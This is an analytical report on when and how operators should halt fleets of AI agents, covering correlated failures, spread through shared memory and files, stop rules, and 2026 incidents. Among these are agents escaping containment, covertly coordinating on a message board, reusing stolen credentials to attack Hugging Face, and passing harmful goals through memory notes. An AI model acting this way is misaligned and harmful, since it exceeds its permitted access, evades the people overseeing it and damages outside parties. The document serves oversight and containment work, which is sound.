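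Some situations are difficult for many models, including strong ones. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, checking whether they met their goals and stayed within safety constraints. It also examined the reasons four of the models gave for departing from procedure. Cases where at least three gave the same kind of reason were concentrated in four types of scenario. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model overall, succeeded on 40% of tasks in these scenarios and 80% of comparison tasks. Across all 12 models, a higher overall score went with much less improvement in these scenarios than in others. Replacing a failing version with a better one may therefore not prevent failures in the same situation.

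*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) tested agents working together and found safety violations in more than half of them, which makes it hard to treat each failure as an isolated defect. But the agents could exchange information, and the violations were concentrated partly in those exchanges, so the result doesn't show how much came from tendencies the agents had in common.

There is good evidence for shared triggers of unsafe acts, but no reliable value of r for copies with the same weights. An operator can use the variance formula to see how much a given correlation would matter, but shouldn't assume r is 0.92, the value for ordinary failures.

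### How a canary stage can miss a trigger

Suppose 1,000 instances complete a canary stage without encountering the hazard that led to authority breaks. At the average rates above, the stage would probably be clean, and the operator would move the next 4,000 instances to the new version. If a change to the company's systems then exposed all 4,000 to the hazard, about 1,700 would commit an authority break. That many could fail even if every instance acted independently after encountering the hazard.

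A trigger can appear at any time, so the operator needs limits that apply throughout the life of a version and must still be able to halt it after the rollout has finished.

Spreading a test over more days can be more useful than adding instances. A canary stage that runs 1,000 tasks on a single day has an 83% chance of missing the trigger that makes 6% of tasks fail on one day in six. Running 50 tasks a day for 18 days lowers that chance to about 4%, with only 900 tasks in total. Wald's test could pass the version after a single day when the trigger is absent, because it assumes that runs are independent.

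Running more instances helps measure how often some faults occur. If instances make a mistake at random in ordinary work, 10,000 varied tasks will give a much more precise estimate of the rate than 1,000. Extra runs add little when they repeat the same prompt, files and tools under the same conditions.

Waiting 18 days is inconvenient, and a trigger that appears once a year would take far longer to observe. The operator can instead create unusual conditions in an isolated test, for example by setting the clock to 29 February, making a tool return an error, removing a required file or giving the agent an ambiguous instruction. Twenty runs under each of 50 conditions will usually reveal more triggers than 1,000 runs under one, although they measure the failure rate under any single condition less precisely.

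Testing each condition separately can miss failures that appear when conditions are combined. When *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* combined hazards, 18.9% of the failures it flagged had not appeared in any of the matching runs with a single hazard. Fifty conditions make 1,225 possible pairs, so an operator would have to choose the most plausible or dangerous ones to test. Operators also can't test triggers they haven't thought of, which is one reason to release in stages even after careful testing.

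If failures are correlated, a stop rule should count similar failures over short periods in addition to tracking the monthly average. A version with a 1% failure rate would rarely exceed a threshold of 20 failures per 1,000 tasks if its failures were independent. If the failures came from a trigger that appears one day in six, the same version would have no failures on most days and about 60 per 1,000 tasks on a bad one, or about 1,200 that day in a fleet of 20,000. The monthly average would be 1% in both cases.

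After one severe failure, the operator can estimate how likely other instances are to repeat it by giving 50 fresh instances the same task, in isolation and without real permissions. If 40 repeat the act, any instance that meets the same conditions is at serious risk of repeating it, so the operator should halt every instance that might meet them. If none repeats it, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 6% for the failure rate on that task. A rate near that limit would still be far too high for a severe act, so the operator should keep investigating. The test may also have missed the trigger, for example because a faulty tool has started working again.

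### Whether mixing models helps

Operators can reduce shared failures by using more than one model, but by less than if the models failed independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems. On average, about 66% of pairs of solutions to a problem failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The figure was about 72% for tests of extreme or unusual inputs.

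Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes among five solutions. Voting among solutions from the same model gave 24% of the improvement that would have been possible if the solutions had failed independently. Mixing models raised this to 44%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, so giving copies of one model different instructions is unlikely to be a good substitute for using different models.

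Ron and colleagues found a larger benefit from voting. Single programs failed 387 of the million tests on average, while groups of three failed 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting mostly protected against an unusually bad program, and it could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

Voting can also make results worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and they often outvoted the ones that got it right.

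Choosing models that behave differently seems more useful than choosing different brands. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the patterns in text from 38 models, then checked how often the models shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance.

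Models have to vote on an agent's action before the agent takes it, since a later vote won't restore a deleted record. Splitting a fleet between two models also limits the damage from a trigger that affects only one of them, and it may let half the service continue during a halt. But the operator then has to test both models. If each gets 500 canary tasks instead of one model getting 1,000, a clean result shows only that each model's failure rate is below 0.6%, not 0.3%, even if the runs are independent.

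A broken tool or a misleading document can still affect both halves of the fleet. Ghanem argues that ordinary programs with fixed rules can be more independent safeguards against the faults they cover. For example, a database could block any deletion that a person hasn't approved, whatever the model's weights. This rule would stop the 500 instances with the faulty calendar tool from deleting accounts on 29 February, unless the people approving the deletions relied on the same calendar.

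## Whether failures spread through shared state

Suppose the calendar tool works properly on 29 February, but one instance misreads the date and saves an incorrect list of expired accounts to a shared file. Other instances open the file and delete the accounts on it. By noon, hundreds of instances have deleted accounts that customers still use. A broken calendar tool would have had the same result, but here one instance made the mistake and it spread to the others through the file.

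If the failures have a cause common to all instances, such as a broken calendar, cutting contact between the instances changes nothing, because each still gets the wrong date. If they spread through a bad file, removing it stops new failures, even though the weights and tasks stay the same. An operator who can't tell whether the calendar or the file is responsible can cut half of the suspected instances off from the file and compare the two halves. Before the test, it would be wise to remove the permission to delete accounts from all the suspected instances and count attempted deletions instead.

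### Routes from one instance to another

Many operators give their agents persistent memory, meaning notes that an instance writes during one task and later instances load automatically. An unsafe note can therefore reach an instance that starts days after the operator stopped the one that wrote it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists more ordinary problems with shared memory: notes may reach instances that shouldn't see them, outdated facts may keep circulating, notes may contradict each other, and nobody may know where a note came from. After a halt, an operator with no record of which instance wrote each note can't find and remove everything the failing instance wrote.

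Files work similarly, except that an instance usually has to find and open them. A cache keeps copies of material that instances have already fetched, so if one instance saves a bad copy, later instances may receive it when they request the original.

If one instance finds a credential, such as a password or access key, and posts it where others can read it, they can all gain the same access. When a whole group uses the same credential from the start, the service's records may show only one account, so the operator can't easily tell which instance did what. Revoking the credential then cuts off the entire group.

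Instances can also influence each other through messages and through data they pass to tools. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which a malicious email caused an AI email assistant to pass on its instructions to the user's contacts, whose own assistants passed them on again.

Failures spread most slowly through training. If a model earns rewards in training for an unsafe method, later versions become more likely to use it. A failure that first spread between instances then has a common cause, because all instances of a later version share the same tendency.

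*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, reports that harmful content spreads more readily among agents that share a memory than among agents with separate ones. It also describes a study of "memory contagion", in which a biased evaluator's judgements remained in stored records and affected later agents that read them. The study found no level of contamination low enough to be safe. It covered only one kind of fault, but the result counts against any rule that tolerates a small share of bad records in a shared store.

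### Experiments on inherited failures

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay et al., 2026) tested whether an instance with a harmful goal could get a later instance to carry it out. The first instance lacked the tool, permission or opportunity to act on the goal. The second had ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, but also had the chance to do the harm. In one scenario, the first instance believed that a folder of documentation was dangerous but couldn't delete it, so it left a note in memory. The second instance read the note and deleted the folder, which was the team's only copy of the documentation.

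The experiment covered 20 scenarios and 11 models. When the first instance's prompt stated the harmful goal outright, the second instance carried it out in 58% of runs. The rate was 18% when the prompt described only what the first instance valued, and zero when the prompt was neutral. These figures measure how easily a goal can pass to another instance once one has it. Das and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts that worked, so the experiment doesn't measure how often instances acquire such goals on their own.

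Removing the memory tool greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because some instances wrote their notes to files instead. In the scenarios where Das and colleagues compared defences, the harmful goal succeeded in 71% of runs with memory and 11% without it. Having another model check each note before it was stored reduced the rate from 71% to 34%. The checker did better with openly harmful notes than with notes that read like ordinary office policy.

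The harmful notes did not reliably weaken over time either. In eight of the tests, up to 100 unrelated sessions added their own material to the memory, and in five of the eight the harmful note still worked about as well at the end. In one test where it stopped working, a later instance had added a warning that the note was malicious, so corrections can evidently spread through shared memory too.

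A new model can inherit memory written by an older one. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol took the harmful action in one of eight runs when another instance of the same model had written the memory, and in five of eight when the weaker GPT-5 Mini had. If an operator rolls back to an earlier, supposedly safe version but keeps the memory, that version may therefore repeat the failure. This is a good reason to follow Lonkar's advice and restore an earlier copy of the memory too.

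Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested what agents do when they take over another agent's work. They gave agents a half-finished task in which the previous agent was about to do something forbidden, and told them only to continue. In the four main model setups, agents did something forbidden in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of these inherited tasks. When asked directly for the same forbidden act, agents did it less often than when they inherited the task, by 5 to 45 percentage points.

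This experiment was small, with 20 scenarios per setup, each run once. The agents also received the unsafe work as though it were their own earlier work, and a message from an unfamiliar source might influence them less. Wu and colleagues say they have not shown a failure spreading through a whole population unaided. Still, the gap between the two rates is a problem for canary stages, because a stage in which nothing goes wrong measures the low rate. It gives little evidence of how the same instances will behave after one of them has left unsafe work for the others to find.

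Instances may also have more contact than their operator intended. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public setups for testing agents. Two supposedly separate environments could exchange information under one coding tool's default settings, and changing the network settings prevented this. Another setup kept its environments apart by default. An operator who plans to halt only part of a fleet should test whether the parts are separate.

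### Why the rate of growth matters more than the fraction

Wu and colleagues borrow a formula from the study of epidemics. Let d be the number of other instances that a failing instance reaches before someone stops or corrects it, and let q be the chance that each of them adopts the failure. On average, each failing instance then causes

R = d × q

further failures. If each one reaches five others and 10% of those adopt the failure, R is 0.5. The failure dies out, and a single initial case leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 cases, counting the first. If 40% adopt it, R is 2, and the number of new cases can double with every round until few unaffected instances remain.

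Stopping only the instances that fail can be enough to contain the spread, provided the monitor finds them quickly. Suppose R, the average number of other instances that each failing instance causes to fail, is 2. If the monitor then finds each failing instance in a quarter of the time it took before, each one reaches roughly a quarter as many others, and R falls to about 0.5. The case for tolerating a few failures depends on R staying below 1, and a low failure rate in the canary stage doesn't show that it will.

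Suppose, for illustration, that the number of failing instances grows by half every hour, starting from one. After t hours, 1.5^t instances are failing.

| Hours since the first failure | Failing instances | Share of a fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 58 | 5.8% |
| 12 | 130 | 13% |

If failures start with one instance and grow by 50% an hour, a rule that halts a fleet of 1,000 when 10% of instances are failing would take effect after ln(100)/ln(1.5), or about 11.4 hours. If the halt takes another two hours, the number of failing instances would rise from 100 to about 225. Percentage thresholds work less well in larger fleets because they trigger later. In a fleet of 20,000, the same rule would take effect after almost 19 hours, when 2,000 instances were failing.

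The operator could instead halt when the number of failing instances has at least tripled in three hours and has reached ten. Growth of 50% an hour more than triples the number in three hours, so this rule would halt a fleet of any size just before the sixth hour, with about ten instances failing.

Measuring growth also helps when the monitor misses some failures. If it consistently catches half of them, the observed count is half the true count but still grows by 50% an hour. Both rules would take effect about 1.7 hours late. When each rule took effect, about 20 instances would have failed under the growth rule and 200 under the 10% rule.

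The minimum is ten failing instances because a small count can triple by chance. If three instances are failing on average, independently of one another, ten or more will be failing at about one in 900 hourly checks. A lower minimum would catch spread earlier but cause more false alarms.

Failures can increase rapidly without spreading from one instance to another. When an operator expands a new version from 1,000 instances to 5,000, the number of failures should rise fivefold, so the operator should measure failures per instance on that version. A common cause can also make hundreds of instances fail within minutes, too fast for a rule that compares one hour with the next. To catch that case, the operator needs a limit on the fraction of instances that fail as well as a limit on growth.

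### The halting decisions of summer 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of unsafe behaviour spreading between instances. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, in environments it had cut off from the internet and believed were isolated from each other. But the agents all installed software from one internal service, and many used the same credential for it.

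The first signs came during training in May. According to OpenAI, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI does not report a halt at that stage.

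On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, where they found that agents were using the service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Responders didn't learn until July that agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before the alert, but they already knew that supposedly isolated agents were in contact. A stop rule based on boundaries, such as the one OpenAI adopted in August, would probably have required a pause.

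The agents' activity grew until the service failed late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and discovered the administrator access. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service without the shared credential. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that the rebuild erased the messages and that OpenAI paused some evaluations while it made repairs.

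This was a scoped halt aimed at a shared component, and it would have been reasonable if the only problem had been a flaw in the service. But OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how much the contact between agents mattered. They fixed the entry point but did not change the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Its report does not describe testing beforehand whether the agents would find another way to communicate. On 8 July the agents regained access to the internet and set up a new message board on the rebuilt service. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that shared information through the board broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

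Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found the connection with Hugging Face, blocked any new runs and cut back the research environment's network access.

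OpenAI then widened the halt from the evaluation to the model. By 23 July it had shut down all known work with the family of internal models that had led the attack, and on 25 July it stopped training and running models derived from the main one. On 29 July it shut down one more model from the family, which it had overlooked. An operator can't halt every instance of a model without a complete list of where the model is running. OpenAI later restarted its research one workload at a time.

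OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though the company is judging its own system in hindsight. Better monitoring also addresses only part of the problem, because people had already seen the message board on 27 June and decided to let the run continue.

### METR's counts and the 10% threshold

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Most of the analysis depended on AI agents that sometimes made mistakes, so the figures are approximate.

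OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the exact number isn't public, so the percentages depend on an assumed total. If there were 20,000 agents, 3.5% of the fleet took part in the attack and 6% were on the board. If there were 50,000, the figures are 1.4% and 2.4%. A rule that halted the fleet only when 10% of it misbehaved would probably never have taken effect. It might have if the total was close to 10,000, or if far fewer agents were running at any one moment.

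The percentages are very different among the agents that shared the board. METR found 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% during 11 July. A 10% threshold would have worked if OpenAI had applied it to the agents on the board, but OpenAI would have had to know that they formed a group.

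Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, so the number had almost quadrupled every hour on average. Over the next three hours it rose only to 76, or about 13% an hour. It then climbed to around 1,200 over several days, partly because OpenAI launched more agents. A rule to halt the run if the number tripled within three hours would have stopped it on the first night, about two days before the break-in at Hugging Face. An operator who first measured growth at the sixth hour might have concluded that the problem was fading. Operators should therefore apply a growth rule from the start, and a later slowdown shouldn't cancel the halt.

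The failures had a common cause, but they also spread between agents. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Tasks that seemed impossible gave many agents the same reason to cheat, whether or not they had been in contact. On the board, they then found methods, stolen credentials and examples of other agents cheating. METR quotes one agent's reasoning for continuing an attack it knew to be out of bounds: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

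Cutting off the board would still have left hundreds of agents with impossible tasks. Some would have kept looking for ways to cheat, but they would have had to do it alone. METR believes the group reached several results that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached by itself, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

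A partial halt happened by accident early on 12 July, when a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why they stopped. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents still had the credentials and instructions on the board, and the attack continued until Hugging Face shut them out the next day. Stopping the main coordinators wasn't enough to end the attack while the other agents could still read what they had written.

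### What outlasted the message board

OpenAI erased the first board on 6 July, and two days later agents set up another by a different method. OpenAI says these agents ran a model it had trained while the first board existed. When it reviewed its training records, it found that agents had occasionally learned to communicate through improvised channels, and that training had reinforced this. In one of the training runs that produced the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, became much more common.

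Wiping the board deleted the messages, but if the model had learned to look for other agents, it would still have that habit afterward. OpenAI thinks the habit came from legitimate training, in which agents used an official tool to work together and did better when they cooperated.

That explanation fits the order of events, but it rests on OpenAI's account, since METR's remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The agents may also have come up with the idea independently. According to METR, the agent that started the main board was looking for a way to cheat when it discovered that it could write to the service. About seven hours later, after noticing other agents there, it thought of using the service to ask them for help. It didn't know that agents had set up a smaller board earlier the same day. Two separate discoveries within hours of each other could mean that the model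 had learned the trick in training, or that any capable agent with an impossible task and a shared service would think of it.

A developer could test whether training caused this behavior by giving copies of the model saved before and after the first board appeared the same impossible tasks and an empty shared folder in a sealed environment. If only the later copies started leaving messages for other agents, training would be the likely cause. If both did, the tasks and the folder would be enough to explain it. OpenAI's report doesn't include such a comparison.

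The source of the behaviour affects how much to halt. If it comes from the environment, an operator can repair the environment and restart the same model. If training put it in the weights, the operator should keep every instance of that version away from shared services, or return to a copy from before the training, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI resumed on 7 July after repairing only the environment, but later that month it also locked the weights away.

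Halting the model alone would also not have been enough. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different internal model found access keys that other agents had left in the service's cache during the earlier attack, and used them to regain administrator access. The new agents hadn't taken part in the original break-in. To prevent this, an operator who has stopped every failing instance still has to clear the shared state and replace every credential those instances could have seen.

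### From a test environment to ordinary use

The agents in the attack were in a test for which OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, to measure what the models could do. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. Many of the agents had large budgets, and some ran for days. The test left thousands of agents to work on their own on hacking problems, some of them impossible, which few customers do.

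In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. It also found that its automatic reviewer for coding agents would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. So METR's counts are not a sound basis for predicting how many deployed agents would join an attack.

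But those experiments measured how often an agent goes wrong on its own. OpenAI reports no test of whether an agent with the same protections would join in after finding a board full of other agents' plans. The results from Wu and colleagues suggest that the rates of these two failures can differ widely. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, the later instances also had ordinary instructions, and many still followed the harmful notes. A safeguard that makes the first failure 100 times rarer may do much less to prevent the second and third.

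The conditions that let failures spread are also common outside tests. A company's coding agents may share a code repository, a package service and a set of credentials, and its office agents may share a memory. Operators can give each customer a separate memory and each instance its own credential, and can record which instances read and write each item. Separation has drawbacks, because agents often share information for good reasons. *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, which Wu and colleagues cite, found that defences against spreading instructions can also make agents worse at working together.

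Records of which instances read a shared memory can change which ones the operator should halt. In the invented case, three instances failed and 40 used the suspected tool. Suppose one of the three also wrote a bad note to a shared memory at ten o'clock, and 600 instances, some of them on the old version, have read the memory since. The operator should first stop all writing to the memory and restore the copy from before ten. It should then halt the 600 readers as well as the tool's 40 users, because the readers may already have the note in their contexts. Without a record of who read the memory, the operator would have to halt every instance that had access to it.

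## Whether a halt comes in time and what it costs

Halting everything that read the bad note takes time, and any instance that has picked the note up can act on it until it stops. The operator has to detect the failure, decide what to halt, and then carry out the halt. The number of harmful acts in the meantime is roughly

N × a × (T_detect + T_decide + T_stop)

where N is the number of instances with the fault, a is the number of harmful acts each one commits per hour, and the three delays are in hours.

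Suppose 1,000 instances each commit an average of 0.001 harmful acts an hour, or one an hour across the group. They will commit an average of 0.3 acts if the whole halting process takes 18 minutes and 2.8 acts if it takes 2.8 hours. If the acts are independent, the chance of at least one rises from 26% to 94%. If the unsafe behavior spreads and the group's rate of harmful acts grows by half every hour, the average rises to about 5.2 acts over 2.8 hours but stays at about 0.3 over 18 minutes.

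Detection can take far longer than the other two steps. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for medical services. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The authorities said the agent had not reached any individual's personal data. A fault that caused one harmful act an hour would cause about 1,300 in the 54 days OpenAI took to discover the access. An operator that took that long to notice a fault would gain almost nothing by deciding faster.

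Some acts are over before anyone could stop them. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in September, in which an internal model published a researcher's access token, a kind of password, in a public code repository. Halting the model a minute later could prevent another leak but would not undo that one. To prevent acts like this, the operator needs a check before the agent acts, such as a person's approval.

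### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Under its August 2026 rule, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up concerning activity. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to either show that the alarm is false or pause the activity. In the monitoring system, detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a small piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine what the agent did and whatever reasoning is available.

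A violation could therefore continue for an hour without anyone breaking the rule. That hour excludes the time before the detectors detect anything and the time needed to carry out the pause.

The rule matters most when staff can't tell whether an alert is real. Suppose ten of these alerts come in and two are real. Within 30 minutes, staff confirm one of the real ones and show that five others are false. The other four, one of them real, remain unresolved. If staff had to prove a violation before pausing, they would pause one activity and let a real violation continue. Under OpenAI's rule, they pause five, which stops both violations but also pauses three activities unnecessarily.

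Under the criterion for a scoped halt, with harm of $100,000 per act and a halting cost of $5 per instance-hour, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 5%. The unresolved alerts have a 25% chance of being real, which justifies a pause. Each of the ten alerts was already above the threshold when it arrived, with a 20% chance of being real, so on these figures staff should pause the activity immediately and investigate afterwards. Investigating first makes sense if real alerts are much rarer, or if even a short pause does lasting damage.

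Much also depends on what explanation staff accept as conclusive. A research team that wants its run to finish may accept a weaker one than a security team would.

The rule covers training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools after deciding on 7 August that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Where OpenAI's separate monitor for developers only sends alerts, the delay depends on whether the developer has someone on duty to read them.

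OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much inference compute (the computing power models use while they work) as the models it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. With a fixed amount of hardware, monitoring would take about a sixth of the total. Suppose 1,000 instances each use $1 of computing an hour. Monitoring them would cost $200 an hour, or about $1.75 million a year. If a fault causes one harmful act an hour and each act does $100,000 of harm, monitoring would cover its cost by shortening one such failure a year by 17.5 hours.

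Monitoring can't shorten the delay before a halt when it misses the unsafe act. Fortune reports that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

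### The incident of 20 September 2026

A month after OpenAI announced the rule, an agent in a training run reached an outside service it was not supposed to have access to. The table gives approximate times, and the last column applies them to the group that commits one harmful act an hour.

| Event | Minutes after the agent reached the service | Harmful acts by then in the example |
|---|---|---|
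| The monitor raises an alert | 15 | 0.25 |
| A person acknowledges the alert | 18 | 0.3 |
| A 30-minute limit for deciding would expire | 45 | 0.75 |
| Staff stop the run | 168 | 2.8 |

OpenAI detected the problem in half the time it allows for an alert, but was slow to stop the run. According to its incident report, quoted in Business Standard, the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after one of them acknowledged the alert.

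The 30-minute rule covers only alerts with the highest priority, and it isn't clear whether this alert was one of them. The monitoring had underrated some similar cases. If this alert had the highest priority, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. If it had a lower priority, they may not have broken the rule, but then the rule didn't cover an agent that had escaped its network restrictions.

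People who expect a system to shut down a dangerous run may assume a run is safe because the system hasn't stopped it. A stop rule can prevent this mistake by requiring the person on duty to stop the run by hand if an automatic shutdown hasn't taken effect within, say, two minutes, and to investigate the alert afterward.

Staff also need to confirm that a halt has worked, because OpenAI warns developers that a pause notice doesn't prove the work has stopped. After a halt, they should count the running instances again and check the systems those instances were using for new activity.

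OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn quotes Micah Carroll, who leads some of OpenAI's safety preparations, describing a wider halt that covered all inference for those models. The pause gave OpenAI time to search for related faults. In its tests, agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across boundaries meant to separate them. If OpenAI had fixed only the gap the agent used on 20 September and restarted the next day, those other routes would have stayed open.

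The Tribune reports that OpenAI improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, so outsiders could not question the restart beforehand. The best evidence that OpenAI has fixed its shutdown systems would be a series of timed tests on live runs.

### What a halt costs

OpenAI says that securing its research environments after the Hugging Face attack caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not given a dollar figure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. The expense and delays mostly affected OpenAI, but halting a fleet that works for customers also disrupts other people's work.

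Stopping an instance halfway through a transaction can cause errors. If it has paid an invoice but not yet recorded the payment, the instance that takes over may pay again. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 instances are making payments when the order to halt arrives, and each interrupted payment costs $200 to sort out. Stopping immediately would cost $10,000. Letting the instances finish their current step would take another five minutes, during which a faulty group would do about $8,300 of harm on average, so waiting would cost slightly less even if the group were certain to be faulty. If each unsafe act did $1 million of harm, the operator should stop all the instances at once and repair the payments later. In either case, the instances that have already failed should stop immediately.

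The EU's AI Act similarly requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or equivalent procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". Perez points out that laws of this kind rarely specify what a safe state is. For an agent that makes payments, a safe state could mean that every payment it has started is either complete or cancelled, and that a record shows which.

Outages give some idea of how a halt would affect the services that depend on a fleet. During a worldwide ChatGPT outage, users filed more than 30,000 reports in an hour with Downdetector, a site that tracks such problems, according to Reporter.gr's *Παγκόσμιο κρασάρισμα για το ChatGPT*. Businesses and developers who had connected their own tools to OpenAI's systems reported that their workflows and automated tasks had stopped. The outage shows how quickly a halt at one company can affect others, though the count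 measures complaints rather than losses, and a planned halt can come with a warning.

An operator can keep the service running by returning to an older version, but that version has faults too. On OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, rolling back from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol after one severe act would have more than doubled the number of severe flags. A rollback reduces failures only by the difference between the two versions' failure rates, so the operator should compare those rates for the kind of failure at issue before rolling back.

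The older version's faults may also be hard to notice. Shelby describes a model that assesses credit applications while the firm gradually takes on a different kind of customer. The model processes every application on time, so ordinary monitoring shows a healthy service, but its decisions get steadily worse. The same could happen if the company brings back an older version after its tools, files or customers have changed.

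If false alarms halt a large fleet on most days, staff will soon stop trusting the monitor. They may take longer to respond, raise the threshold for an alert, or move urgent work to systems the monitor doesn't cover. Each of these delays the halt when a real failure occurs, so false alarms do harm beyond the hours of work lost that day.

### Who may stop and who may restart

Perez's first example is a simple stop mechanism, the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Other passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes. The button was marked and anyone was allowed to press it, but nobody did until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Giving everyone the authority to stop something doesn't guarantee that anyone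 will use it. Pressing the button unnecessarily can also injure people, because the steps stop suddenly.

OpenAI's rule has a similar weakness. The company pages three teams and expects "those teams" to pause the activity, so each could wait for another to act. There is no evidence that this caused the delay in September. OpenAI could still prevent it by naming one person on each shift who must decide, and a deputy who takes over after five minutes.

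Stopping and restarting need different rules. A mistaken halt usually loses some hours of work, while a mistaken restart puts the fault back into use after everyone has stopped looking for it. It makes sense to let the engineer on duty halt a group alone, without having to justify the decision first. A restart should need the agreement of someone who isn't responsible for the release schedule, based on the kind of evidence the operator decided before the halt to require. These rules also reduce the pressure on the engineer, who only has to judge whether there is a serious doubt about safety.

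Perez collected about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI systems and had two language models from different companies classify them independently. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, while cases of harm to information, the economy or society mostly lacked a person or body with the authority to do so.

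The 80% figure probably overstates the problem. A system that someone stops early may do too little damage to appear in a collection of incidents. The two language models may also have made the same mistakes, since models from different companies often do. The difference between the kinds of harm is more useful, because it suggests that giving an official the power to halt a fleet of agents will achieve little if the operator can't carry out the order.

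Control over agents is also divided. The developer controls the weights, a cloud company may control the computers, a customer sets the tasks, and other firms own the websites and tools that the agents use. In July the victim, Hugging Face, ended the attack. Perez proposes that everyone who can halt an agent should have a legal duty to maintain that ability. He would also give the authorities emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on.

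US law doesn't yet specify who may order a halt. When the government acted against Anthropic's two models in June 2026, it used export controls and published no specific security finding. According to an Axios report cited by Perez, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected to the process. It said the way around its safeguards was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. An order this fast may be justified in an emergency, but without published evidence or a settled procedure, neither the company nor the public can tell whether this one was justified or what would be enough to lift it.

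The restart was more orderly than the halt, with access returning in stages. Perez observes that current laws on stopping AI contain almost nothing about this kind of orderly restart.

### Commercial pressure

The operator loses money as soon as it halts a fleet, but much of the harm from keeping it running may fall on others. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

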